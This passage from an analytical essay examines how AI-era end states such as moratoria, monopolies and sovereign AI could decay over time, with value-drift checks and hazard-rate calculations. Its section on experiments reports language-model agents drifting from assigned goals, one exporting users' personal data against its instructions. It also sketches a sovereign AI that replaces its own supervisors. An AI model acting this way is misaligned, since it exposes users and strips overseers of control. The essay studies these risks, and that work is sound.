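or about 1 in 100,000. But copies of one AI may all fail together, like auditors who rely on the same AI. If there is also a 0.1 per cent chance of something misleading all five at once, the majority will be wrong about 1 time in 1,000.

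| Copies voting | Chance of a wrong decision if copies drift independently | Chance with a 0.1% shared cause as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 770 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Adding copies quickly stops helping when they can fail together. Over 1,000 major decisions, five independent copies would have about a 1 per cent chance of ever choosing wrongly, compared with about 64 per cent with the shared cause. Making the copies differ, for example by giving them different backgrounds, would help more than adding more of the same kind. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends using voting only to counter drift that is effectively random.

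An institution with complicated values would also have to choose between giving every AI its own understanding of those values and training its AIs to do what a central interpreter would want. Finnveden and his co-authors tentatively favour the central interpreter. Supervisors could check whether a system correctly predicted the interpreter's rulings, which is easier than checking whether it understood a value such as justice. A system that met an unfamiliar case would ask the interpreter for a ruling instead of guessing.

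However, if the central interpreter drifted, every obedient system would follow it. The institution could have several interpreters that resolved their disagreements before issuing a ruling, but they would need to differ enough that they wouldn't all make the same mistake.

Supervisors can drift too, especially if they read the same argument that changed the system they are checking. Tools for inspecting an AI's internal computations might let supervisors see that its goals had changed without learning why. If a few unaffected supervisors noticed the change, they could report it and have both the system and the other supervisors reset.

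*AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that doing this to human minds would be seriously wrong. It might also be wrong to do it to AI systems if they have experiences or interests that matter morally. The paper suggests that designers might be able to build minds that these procedures would not harm, but leaves the question open.

### Telling drift from learning

A sovereign AI that never changed its mind would govern badly, so its supervisors need to distinguish value drift from a reasonable response to new facts. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests three signs of drift.

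- The AI wants something that plainly contradicts its original values, if those values were clear enough for any sensible listener to recognise the contradiction.
- A less informed copy hears a short but faithful summary of what the AI now wants, and is confident that the AI has broken a rule that the copy never wanted broken.
- The AI's judgement depends on something that it agrees ought to be irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

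Suppose a sovereign AI's task is to keep human elections free. If it proposes to abolish elections, it clearly contradicts its original values. If it wants AI advisers to vote on people's behalf, a fresh copy of the AI might object as soon as it heard a summary of the proposal. If ten copies consider whether digital minds should vote, and only those that heard the favourable arguments first say yes, the decision depends on the order of the arguments.

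Each check can give the wrong answer. If an AI built in 1700 had started with the views of the European governments of the time, and a later version had concluded that slavery should end, a fresh copy might well have objected that property rights must never be broken. Comparing the two would then have classed moral progress as drift. The check on the order of arguments can err the other way, because it would miss a bad argument that persuaded every copy regardless of order.

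These checks are therefore better at showing whether the AI has kept its original values than whether a change is an improvement. That is enough if the builders got the values right, but if they didn't, good supervision would preserve their errors.

### What stability could cost

Some questions might keep dividing the copies, or keep leading the working AI to conclusions that fresh copies rejected. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a cautious institution could avoid these questions. It could choose an option that was safe but not ideal, then use a weak AI to recognise the troublesome argument and keep it away from the other AIs. An institution more afraid of drift could stop all philosophical inquiry that might unsettle its values, in its own systems and in the rest of the world. Even incoherent values could then last indefinitely, because nobody would be allowed to discover the incoherence.

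This would give up many of the options that an end state is supposed to preserve. The "long reflection" that Convergence Analysis hopes for would be impossible if the AI banned the most important arguments. Stopping technological progress as well would further reduce the risk of drift, but it might trap everyone on Earth until the ageing Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

The paper also considers whether all institutions that pursued philosophy seriously might eventually reach similar conclusions, whatever values they started with. This could happen if moral realism is true, meaning that some moral claims are correct regardless of what anyone thinks. In that case, an institution could preserve whatever values it liked only by refusing to investigate certain questions. A sovereign AI would then have to start with values close to the ones that reflection leads to, give up its starting values,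 or stop reflecting.

A better design might commit the AI to accepting changes that people endorse, for example through a free vote. The AI would still be sovereign, because nobody could force it to obey. But all of humanity's remaining choices would depend on that commitment, so drift in it would be worse than drift in most of the AI's other values.

### How confident Finnveden and his co-authors are

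Finnveden and his co-authors regard their arguments about storing information and preventing outside disruption as solid. They are less certain that AI systems would adopt and keep the intended values. They know of no credible objection to complete stability but have no argument that rules out every source of drift. Overall, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

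They are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, because it could stagnate completely. To remain stable for a trillion years, it would have to leave Earth and survive whatever physical events it met. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think such a society is more likely than not to be possible, and they consider the case for at least a 20 per cent probability fairly robust.

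They are therefore most confident about a future that leaves very few options open. They have given less support to the more attractive possibility of an AI that keeps good values while continuing to learn, invent and reconsider.

These are also judgements about what an institution could achieve if it tried. A particular sovereign AI might have careless builders or come out of a race that left no time to test it. Finnveden and his co-authors expect that if nobody solves alignment, misaligned AI systems will probably end up ruling the world. Such a system might keep its values just as well as an aligned one.

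### Experiments on goal drift

Researchers have begun to measure drift in language-model agents, which carry out long tasks by writing messages and using software tools. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt (standing instructions) directed each model either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. The models then received emails and news articles that favoured the opposite goal but did not order them to change. The researchers scored drift from 0 (none, compared with a run without this pressure) to 1 (the maximum).

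When the system prompt only stated the goal, average scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to minimise emissions. Models drifted much less with a stronger prompt that told them to pursue only their assigned goal and completely ignore the other.

In a second test, the models had to pursue profits for a while, then return to their main goal of reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. Its purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, even after 64 steps, but in the hardest conditions it did not always sell all the shares it should have.

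To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the models' earlier actions with nonsense. The models drifted more when the record contained more nonsense, which suggests that they were partly copying the pattern of their past behaviour. Filling the same space with one repeated token (a word or part of a word) generally caused much less drift. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

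Newer models drift much less on the original task but can pick up drift from other models. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift over thirty steps under pressure, except in the older GPT-4o mini. They then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further in the same direction. Across the stock-trading tests, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift.

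In another test, the researchers reversed the goal in the system prompt after fifteen steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. A version of Sonnet that reasoned at length before acting usually switched.

These results matter for resets because a fresh copy begins with its original values but could pick up the drifted values of the system it replaces by reading that system's records. An institution would have to control what its fresh copies read as carefully as it protected the copies themselves.

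How easily models recover from inherited drift depends on the task. Menon and colleagues also tested the models in a simulated emergency room, where their assigned goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages urged them to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered more easily in this test. The example also shows that drift from an assigned goal is not always bad.

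Values from training may sometimes cause an agent to drift from its instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models twelve programming tasks in a row, with a standing instruction to favour one value over another. The code contained comments in favour of the other value. The researchers ran each test ten times.

When the instruction favoured speed and the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini never violated the instruction at the start but did so in every run by the ninth task. It almost never drifted from security towards speed. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar imbalance in some tests. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, sometimes exported users' personal data under pressure without anonymising it, although its instructions required anonymity.

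GPT-5 mini drifted from its instruction, but this may show that a value from training was stable. For a sovereign AI, values from training would probably matter more than a prompt instruction. The Grok result is more worrying because the agent gave up a protective rule under pressure from nothing stronger than comments in a file.

### How much these experiments show

The experiments show that some AI agents can drift from their goals without any hardware fault, and that their own history can contribute. They are weak evidence of how often a far more capable system would drift over centuries. Arike and colleagues tested only goals given in prompts, not goals acquired in training. Their tasks offered a choice between two goals and lasted at most a few dozen steps. None of the models had the resets, votes and supervisors that an institution could use.

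Even a perfect score would be weak evidence about such long periods. If we treat Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 240 runs as independent, seeing no drift in its purchases is still compatible with a true drift rate of about 1.2 per cent per run. At that rate, the model would probably drift at least once in the next hundred runs.

Researchers also don't agree on what to measure. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that testers have no general criterion for goal drift, and that the proposed measures are still early and unstandardised. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) argues that the term covers at least two different failures, each with a different fix. In its experiment, an agent that lost its stored record of commitments abandoned its plan at almost every step, while another measure of drift showed no problem. The agent completed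 none of its tasks, so the result is better for classifying failures than for predicting how often they would occur in useful systems.

Some researchers have studied agents that keep learning, whose situation is closer to a sovereign AI's. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes how an agent that remembers its rewards can learn that breaking rules is rewarded, and how rule-breaking can spread as agents imitate one another. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) claims, by analogy with the physical tendency towards disorder, that agents in a closed society inevitably lose their safety training.

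That claim is too strong to apply to a sovereign AI. Disorder increases in a closed system, but an institution could keep replacing drifted systems with fresh copies from its vaults. The paper does give a reason to think that agents left to supervise one another might drift together, and this kind of shared failure makes voting unreliable.

A more capable AI might understand its goals better and recognise manipulation more easily. The newer models did better on the investment task, which gives some reason for optimism. But a more capable AI would also face stranger situations and more persuasive arguments, including ones it came up with itself, and its supervisors might find its reasoning harder to follow.

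### The likely decay path

A sovereign AI would probably start to drift while the world was changing quickly and it had most to learn. It would meet a case that its builders never considered, such as a man with a million copies of his mind, and choose a reasonable interpretation of its values. That interpretation would become part of the record that later copies of the AI read. Those copies would start from it, instead of from the original interpretation, when they decided the next difficult case.

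Meanwhile, fresh copies from the vault would understand less and less of what they were judging. The institution might brief them for a day at first, and later for a simulated year. Eventually the working AI might decide that their objections came from ignorance and replace them with better-informed supervisors that had learned from the same record. No single ruling would look like a betrayal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same difficulty in today's agents, whose drift is hard to detect because it builds up gradually through actions that each look plausible.

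The institution could interrupt this process by giving the original copies a permanent veto over changes to its basic values, and by keeping those values simple enough for the copies to apply without a long education. A rule like "do not prevent people from holding elections" would probably survive more technological change than "make society just". The veto would slow moral progress as well as drift, so the builders would have to choose carefully which values it covered.

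Without such a veto, drift would be unlikely to reverse itself. A moratorium can recover after a breach if its members still want it, but a sovereign AI whose values have changed would have strong reason to protect the new ones, and it would do so with the same copies, tests and supervisors that its builders had designed to protect the old ones.

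## How decay paths should change the score of each end state

To compare a moratorium and a sovereign AI fairly, we need to know how often each would fail and what would happen afterwards. A moratorium might lapse every few decades, while a sovereign AI might keep its values for thousands of years. Lasting longer doesn't by itself make the sovereign AI the better choice, because governments could restore a lapsed moratorium, but probably nobody could correct an AI whose values had changed.

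One way to find out is to take each end state through five steps.

1. Estimate its hazard rate, the chance that it fails in a given year if it has lasted until then.
2. Decide whether that rate would rise or fall, and how fast.
3. List the conditions that a failure could lead to, with a rough probability for each.
4. Mark the absorbing ones, which the world would never leave.
5. Score security and optionality separately.

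Most of the inputs will be guesses, because nobody has seen these end states in operation. The steps are still useful because they show which guesses a ranking depends on.

### From a yearly risk to a lifetime

If the annual hazard rate stays at h, the chance of lasting n years is (1 − h)ⁿ, and the expected life is about 1/h years. At 1 per cent a year, the expected life is 100 years. The half-life, the time within which the end state has an even chance of failing, is 69 years. It is shorter than the expected life because a few very long lives raise the average. An expected life of 1,000 years needs a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year.

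| Yearly hazard rate | Expected life | Half-life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 34 years | 13% | almost none |
| 1% | 100 years | 69 years | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.3% | 333 years | 231 years | 74% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 693 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 6,931 years | 99% | 90% |

Expected life can mislead when the hazard rate is uncertain. Suppose an end state is equally likely to have an annual hazard rate of 5 per cent or 0.01 per cent (invented figures). Its expected life is about 5,000 years, which easily meets a security standard of several hundred or several thousand years, but it has about an even chance of failing within the first century. Comparing end states by their chance of lasting until a chosen date is therefore safer.

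### What the history of states suggests

Past states offer a very rough starting point for the hazard rate. *The vulnerability of aging states*, a study led by Marten Scheffer, applied a method for studying ageing in people. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), it covered 324 premodern states over five millennia. A person's risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years, so few people live past 100. The states' risk of ending rose over their first two centuries and then levelled off, which allowed some to last for millennia.

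In another study, of historical crises, the average state lasted 201 years, according to the website Resilience. If a state's risk of ending were constant, it would be about 0.5 per cent a year, and the state would have about a 22 per cent chance of lasting 300 years.

These figures don't measure the failure of an end state. A moratorium can collapse while all its members survive, and a monopoly can survive several changes of government. The rise in risk with age may be more useful than the average. If end states aged like premodern states, three quiet decades would be a poor reason to expect a quiet second century. Scheffer and his colleagues leave open why the risk rises. For a moratorium, one likely reason is that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to cheat every year.

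Even a modest yearly rise in the hazard rate can make a moratorium much less likely to last. At a constant rate of 1 per cent a year, a moratorium would have a 74 per cent chance of lasting thirty years. If the rate started at 1 per cent and grew by a tenth each year (again an invented figure), the chance would be about 18 per cent.

### When the risk falls fast enough

A falling hazard rate can turn a short-lived arrangement into a nearly permanent one. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill illustrates lock-in escape velocity with a world government whose leaders can very probably stay in power for ten years. They use those years to secure another twenty, then those twenty to secure forty, and so on. He took the name from the idea that people could live indefinitely if medicine extended their life expectancy faster than they aged.

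To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an end state has a 10 per cent chance of failing in its first decade, and the risk halves every decade after that. The chance that it lasts for ever is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81,

or about 81 per cent. Most of the danger comes early, with a 17 per cent chance of failure in the first thirty years and only about 2 per cent in all the time that follows. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent a decade, the chance of lasting even 1,000 years would be about 0.003 per cent. These two end states would look equally safe in their first decade.

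In general, the chance that an end state lasts until time t is e^(−H), where H is the total hazard up to t. The end state eventually fails if H grows without limit, but it has a chance of lasting forever if H stays below some ceiling. In the halving example, H never exceeds about 0.21, so the chance of lasting forever is e^(−0.21), or about 0.81.

An end state can still be certain to fail eventually even if its hazard rate falls every year. Suppose the rate always equals one divided by the end state's age in years, so that it is 1 per cent at age 100 and 0.1 per cent at age 1,000. An end state that reached its hundredth year would have a 10 per cent chance of reaching its thousandth and a 1 per cent chance of reaching its ten-thousandth.

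The world government may be in this position. If its leaders had a 95 per cent chance of surviving each period, they would have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving the first ten periods, or 10,230 years. After twenty periods, or more than ten million years, the chance would fall to 36 per cent. To rule for ever, they would have to reduce the risk per period as well as lengthen the periods. Ten thousand years is effectively permanent for most purposes, but the difference matters to anyone who hopes that even a bad regime must eventually end.

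For each end state, it helps to ask what would lower the hazard rate. A monopoly can lower it by removing rivals and critics. A sovereign AI can lower it by improving its checks on itself, although it may also meet stranger situations as the world changes. A moratorium or a balance of power has no similar mechanism, and better algorithms tend to raise its hazard rate.

### Where each failure leads

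Suppose end state A fails at 2 per cent a year, but people quickly repair nine failures in ten. End state B fails at only 0.3 per cent a year, but always for good. (Both are invented.) Over a century, A has an 87 per cent chance of failing at least once, compared with 26 per cent for B. But A's rate of irreversible failure is only 0.2 per cent a year, so its chance of irreversible loss within the century is

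1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18 per cent,

while B's is still 26 per cent. Someone who looked only at how often each failed would choose B, even though A is less likely to end in permanent loss.

This result depends on quick repairs. If each repair took five years, and each of those years carried a 2 per cent chance of something irreversible, A's loss over the century would rise to about 29 per cent and B would be slightly better. Restoring a moratorium that has lapsed into racing could easily take five dangerous years.

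Irreversible failures can be hard to identify. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates recoverable disruption from irreversible collapse, permanent human disempowerment and extinction, but points out that a description of the world's state can't establish that the state is irreversible. Two countries with ruined cities and no electricity might look the same, although one still has engineers and seed stocks and the other doesn't. A practical test is to name who could reverse the bad condition and what they would need. If the new rulers could easily stop everyone who might reverse it, the condition is probably absorbing.

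Some failures lead to another end state, whose risks must also count. Suppose a moratorium has a 3 per cent chance each year of lapsing into a race. Half of these races end when governments restore the ban. In the other half someone wins, and the winner has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. If it keeps control, it sets up a monopoly. Ignoring the time spent racing, the chances of each outcome after a century would be roughly as follows.

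| Condition after 100 years | Probability |
|---|---|
| The moratorium is in force | 22% |
| A monopoly has replaced it | 66% |
| Someone has lost control of AI | 12% |

Only the 15 per cent comes from a published model, by Roussel and colleagues, and it is rough too. They based it partly on surveys of more than 2,700 researchers. Between 38 and 51 per cent of those researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on that scale. With these numbers, the moratorium's score would depend mostly on how good the later monopoly was likely to be.

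### Why security and optionality need separate scores

MacAskill and Assadi discuss Nick Bostrom's "Maxipok" rule, which says to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Under this rule, a permanently mediocre future counts the same as an excellent one.

A single score that averages different outcomes can also hide that an end state does well on one and badly on another. Suppose a monopoly has a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of failing to prevent a catastrophe that kills everyone, and a 1.5 per cent yearly chance of permanent capture. The second figure is the rate at which democracies have recently broken down, used here only as an illustration. After a century, the monopoly has about a 90 per cent chance of having prevented extinction, but only about a 20 per cent chance of still leaving humanity free to choose a different future.

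A permanent tyranny could count against both security and optionality, since many definitions of existential catastrophe include it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats biological survival, civilisational capacity and meaningful agency as different aspects of a future. To avoid counting tyranny twice, we can score the first two under security and the third under optionality.

Hazard rates can't determine how much weight each criterion deserves, which is a moral question. Someone who thinks nearly any surviving civilisation would eventually become good will care mainly about security, while someone who expects the first lasting regime to determine most of what follows will give optionality more weight.

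### The five end states compared

The table applies the five steps to the end states in general terms. The last two columns show how decay should change a score that assumed the end state would last.

| End state | Upkeep | Likeliest exit | Can people reverse it? | Effect on security score | Effect on optionality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Lowering the limits, inspecting research and hardware, keeping every capable country inside | Racing, after one government starts a programme as insurance | Often, until somebody wins the race or loses control | Large cut, because racing brings back the original danger | Moderate cut, because a lapse leaves choices open but a completed race may not |
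| Balance of power | Inspecting rivals, renewing assurances, keeping leads small | Racing, followed by a preventive attack or a single winner | Sometimes, while no country has a decisive lead | Large cut | Moderate cut, or a large one if a single winner is likely |
| Defence-dominant world | Patching, monitoring disease, keeping reserves ready | An offensive breakthrough, followed by an arms race or worldwide surveillance | Often for software, rarely after a global pandemic | Moderate to large cut, depending mostly on biology | Moderate cut, because frightened voters may hand power to a central enforcer |
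| Monopoly | Dividing control, keeping auditors independent, limiting emergency powers | Capture by its own leaders | Rarely | Small cut, because a captor also wants to stop rival AI projects | Very large cut |
| Sovereign AI | Testing successors, protecting the original copies and their veto | Value drift | Almost never | Anything from none to total, depending on the new values | Very large cut, unless its commitment to human choice survives |

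The moratorium gets a smaller optionality penalty than the monopoly because its members may still prefer a shared pause to a shared race, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues. A frightening accident could lead them to return to negotiations if inspectors could assure them that their rivals would pause too.

A balance of power needs much the same reassurance all the time. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states would want guarantees that nobody's AI development would upset the balance. They might also want a weaker guarantee that no state would use AI to undermine another's nuclear deterrent, even if the balance shifted. The weaker guarantee seems easier to keep, since it doesn't require states to stay equally powerful.

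If a balance of power lasted because defence was very strong, it would fix the division of territory and wealth, but not necessarily people's beliefs. Forethought notes that ideas could still spread without any shift in power or ownership. This end state should therefore score higher on optionality than a dictatorship whose subjects can't hear other views.

Historical models offer weak support for treating capture as the monopoly's main danger. In the simulation of farming societies in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World*, the largest empires did not last correspondingly long. Rivals annexed about 70 per cent of all states, but all the largest empires collapsed from within, largely because their elites grew too numerous for the positions available.

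A monopoly staffed by AI would have fewer ambitious nobles to satisfy, so the same cause might not apply. The simulation is still a useful reminder that when one kind of failure is removed, another can determine the outcome.

For a sovereign AI, *Until the stars burn out* guesses, with something like 50 per cent confidence, that the yearly probability of a locked-in state ending is between one in 100,000 and one in a trillion. The first figure comes from the 99.999 per cent reliability that telephone and power systems aim for, which measures how often they are briefly out of service, not how likely they are to stop for good. The author admits the comparison may not be relevant. The range is too wide to constrain the score much.

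The same essay more usefully distinguishes a state that ends through catastrophe from one that ends because the AI no longer has a use for it. A sovereign AI might allow elections only because they help it govern peacefully. If it later found a more efficient way to keep the peace, it could end the elections without any change in its values. Anyone scoring this state's optionality should ask whether the AI values human choice as a final goal or only as a means.

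### When self-enforcement protects a mistake

An end state that resists sabotage also tends to resist correction. For example, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could let a country commit irrevocably to retaliating against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliation also hurt the country itself. That would make the threat credible, but nobody could call off the response if the attack turned out to be a false alarm.

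*AGI and Lock-in* proposes stability against everything except endorsed change. This needs some of the same techniques that would lock in specific values. An AI that protects an election from fraud must be able to defeat people who want to interfere, and it will treat people the same way if they want to use force to correct a flaw in the election rules. The founders therefore still have to get those rules right.

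Every route for endorsed change is also a possible route for capture, so there is a trade-off. Suppose founders have a 30 per cent chance of making a serious mistake. A rigid design would never let anyone fix it, but would fail from other causes at only 0.01 per cent a year. An open design would let people fix nine mistakes in ten soon after the founding, but would fail at 0.2 per cent a year because somebody might abuse the amendment procedure. The chance of having an end state that both survives and is free of the mistake is then

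| Years after founding | Rigid design | Open design |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69% | 79% |
| 200 | 69% | 65% |
| 500 | 67% | 36% |

With these invented figures, the open design does better for about 170 years. After that, the accumulated risk of abuse outweighs the benefit of being able to fix mistakes. This suggests starting with an open design and making it harder to change as people become more confident in it. *AGI and Lock-in* also describes this as a possible way for society to stabilise. However, a would-be dictator would also want to close the amendment procedure, and would claim that it was no longer needed.

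In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) suggests a more cautious version of the same process. The leading country might pause frontier AI development for one month. Towards the end of that month, its leaders could decide whether they needed another, based on what they had learned and advice from better AI. Similarly, a global convention could adopt a constitution for only a year and then renegotiate it. He thinks a short pause would be much easier to arrange than one lasting decades.

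A commenter on the essay objected that a series of ever longer constitutions could be a gradual slide into lock-in. Another warned that people who favour fast AI development might oppose even a one-month pause if they expected it to grow into an indefinite one. These objections have some force, since they describe almost the same mechanism that keeps MacAskill's imaginary world government in power.

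If an arrangement continues by default when members can't agree, a minority that benefits can keep it going indefinitely. Requiring members to renew it makes each renewal a real choice, but is also less secure, because one stubborn member or a missed deadline could bring back the danger. Members could reduce that risk by letting an expired pause continue for a short, fixed period that only a new vote could extend.

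### Why openness may not last either

An end state that keeps every option open also needs a way to avoid the bad options, because even a small fixed chance each year of entering a stable condition adds up. At 0.2 per cent a year, the chance of having entered it is about 86 per cent after 1,000 years and more than 99 per cent after 3,000.

What matters then is which stable condition comes first. Suppose an open society has a 0.05 per cent chance each year of settling into a good permanent arrangement and a 0.15 per cent chance of falling into a bad one. It will end up in the bad one three times out of four. If both rates halved, the wait would double on average, but the odds would stay the same. Extra time improves the final result only if people use it to change those odds, for example by learning how to build trustworthy AI or how to stop a coup.

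The argument assumes that the rate stays roughly constant. If it fell fast enough, the society might never enter any stable condition, just as an end state might never fail if its hazard rate fell fast enough. But Finnveden and his co-authors point out that if every stable condition became permanently unlikely, that would suggest some minimal stabilisation had already happened. A society could remain open for a million years only if something reliably stopped each new tyrant. They think some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from eventually becoming permanent.

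This favors end states that strongly protect endorsed change over those that are merely easy to change. A loose balance of power might score well on optionality over fifty years but badly over a thousand, because one party would eventually win.

### Two published rankings

*Ranking the endgames of AI development* ranks twelve outcomes by how good they would be, looking at least 100 to 200 years ahead. The top outcome is a world where a few companies control superintelligence but society decides its values, and where other conscious beings also count. Superintelligence in many hands is second, no superintelligence is third, and AI loyal to its creators is fifth. Worlds of deliberate suffering are last.

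The author makes what he calls the "rather large assumption" that the future stays relatively stationary. His two main reasons are that science may have slowed by then because most discoveries have been made, and that a ruling superintelligence would probably have stable values. The second reason applies best to worlds where AI has taken over, which start at seventh place in his ranking. It applies much less to his first choice, where society controls the values and can change them.

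Suppose his first choice is worth 100 a year and AI loyal to its creators is worth 40. If the companies' leaders had a 1.5 per cent chance each year of permanently escaping society's control, the average value over 200 years would be about 59 a year. A world worth 60 a year that lasted the whole time would score slightly higher. These values are invented, but a ranking can reverse in this way even if nobody changes their mind about which world is nicer.

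One reader of the essay thought that a misaligned AI that chose not to take over, ranked sixth, would be stable only until something disturbed it, and pointed out that a major catastrophe, ranked ninth, is an event humanity might recover from. Another reader asked what could move humanity between outcomes. The author replied that he was thinking of conditions that might dominate the next few centuries or a millennium, and agreed that some were not fully stable. He also thought it would be interesting to study how long an AI dictatorship would last.

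The forum post on the "geopolitical singularity" ranks outcomes by likelihood instead. It treats a unipolar or multipolar world as stable once it arrives, although a multipolar world only has to last until the end of this century to count.

We can illustrate the effect of decay with two rough historical rates, 1.5 per cent a year for the capture of a dominant power and 1.4 per cent a year for the end of a balance. After a century, the post's 17 per cent chance of a unipolar world would have shrunk to about a 4 per cent chance of an unchanged one, and its 25 per cent chance of a multipolar world to about 6 per cent. The other 32 percentage points of good outcomes would have turned into something else. Some of those changes might be improvements, but we can't tell from the published estimates.

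The author also treats a moratorium or mutual sabotage as an intermediate condition that might delay superintelligence by a few decades. He expects that humanity would probably return to a similar fork after a nuclear war as well. On that view, a thirty-year moratorium would be valuable only to the extent that it improved the odds at the fork. If the risk of catastrophe were still the post's 58 per cent when the ban failed, the moratorium would have postponed the danger without reducing it. If safety research had cut the risk to 40 per cent by then, the moratorium would have prevented nearly a third of the expected catastrophes.

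### Common scoring errors

An end state's survival so far can be good evidence that it was always sturdy, but it doesn't show that it is getting sturdier. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) explains why people confuse the two. The Lindy effect is the tendency of some things to have longer futures the longer they have already lasted. It can appear even if each thing's hazard rate never changes, because the fragile ones fail early and leave mostly sturdy ones.

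Suppose a new treaty is equally likely to have a hazard rate of 0.1 or 5 per cent a year. An observer should put the risk in the first year at about 2.6 per cent. If the treaty survives for fifty years, the higher rate looks unlikely, and the observer should lower the estimate to about 0.5 per cent, even though the treaty hasn't become any safer. Someone who mistook the falling estimate for escape velocity might cut the inspection budget and raise the real hazard rate.

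Ord shows that the effect can survive even when a thing gradually becomes more fragile, but it disappears if the hazard rate grows exponentially. A moratorium's hazard rate may grow this way, since the computation needed to break it could shrink by a constant factor each year. Thirty years of success would then give little assurance that the moratorium would last another year.

Comparisons can also go wrong when people describe end states at different levels of detail. Forethought points out that even a pleasant, changing society could count as "locked in" if described loosely enough. About half of the regime changes in autocracies since the Second World War have replaced one autocracy with another, so autocracy lasts longer than any particular autocratic regime. If one proposal is "some body controls AI" and another is "this elected council controls AI", the first will seem more durable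 only because it is vaguer.

| Error | How it shows itself |
|---|---|
| Treating arrival as permanent | The score gives no hazard rate and no date by which the end state might fail |
| Holding the hazard rate constant without a reason | The same yearly figure appears for the first year and the hundredth |
| Treating every failure alike | The ranking follows failure rates exactly and has no list of destinations |
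| Calling a destination absorbing because it is terrible | Nobody has asked who could reverse it and what they would need |
| Relying on expected life | A very long average accompanies a high chance of early failure |
| Mistaking survival for growing strength | The estimated risk falls every year although nobody has improved the safeguards |
| Comparing vague proposals with precise ones | The vaguer proposal always lasts longer |
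| Combining security and optionality too early | A safe dictatorship and a risky democracy receive the same score |
| Counting endorsed change as failure | A moratorium loses points because its members might vote to lift it once AI is safe |
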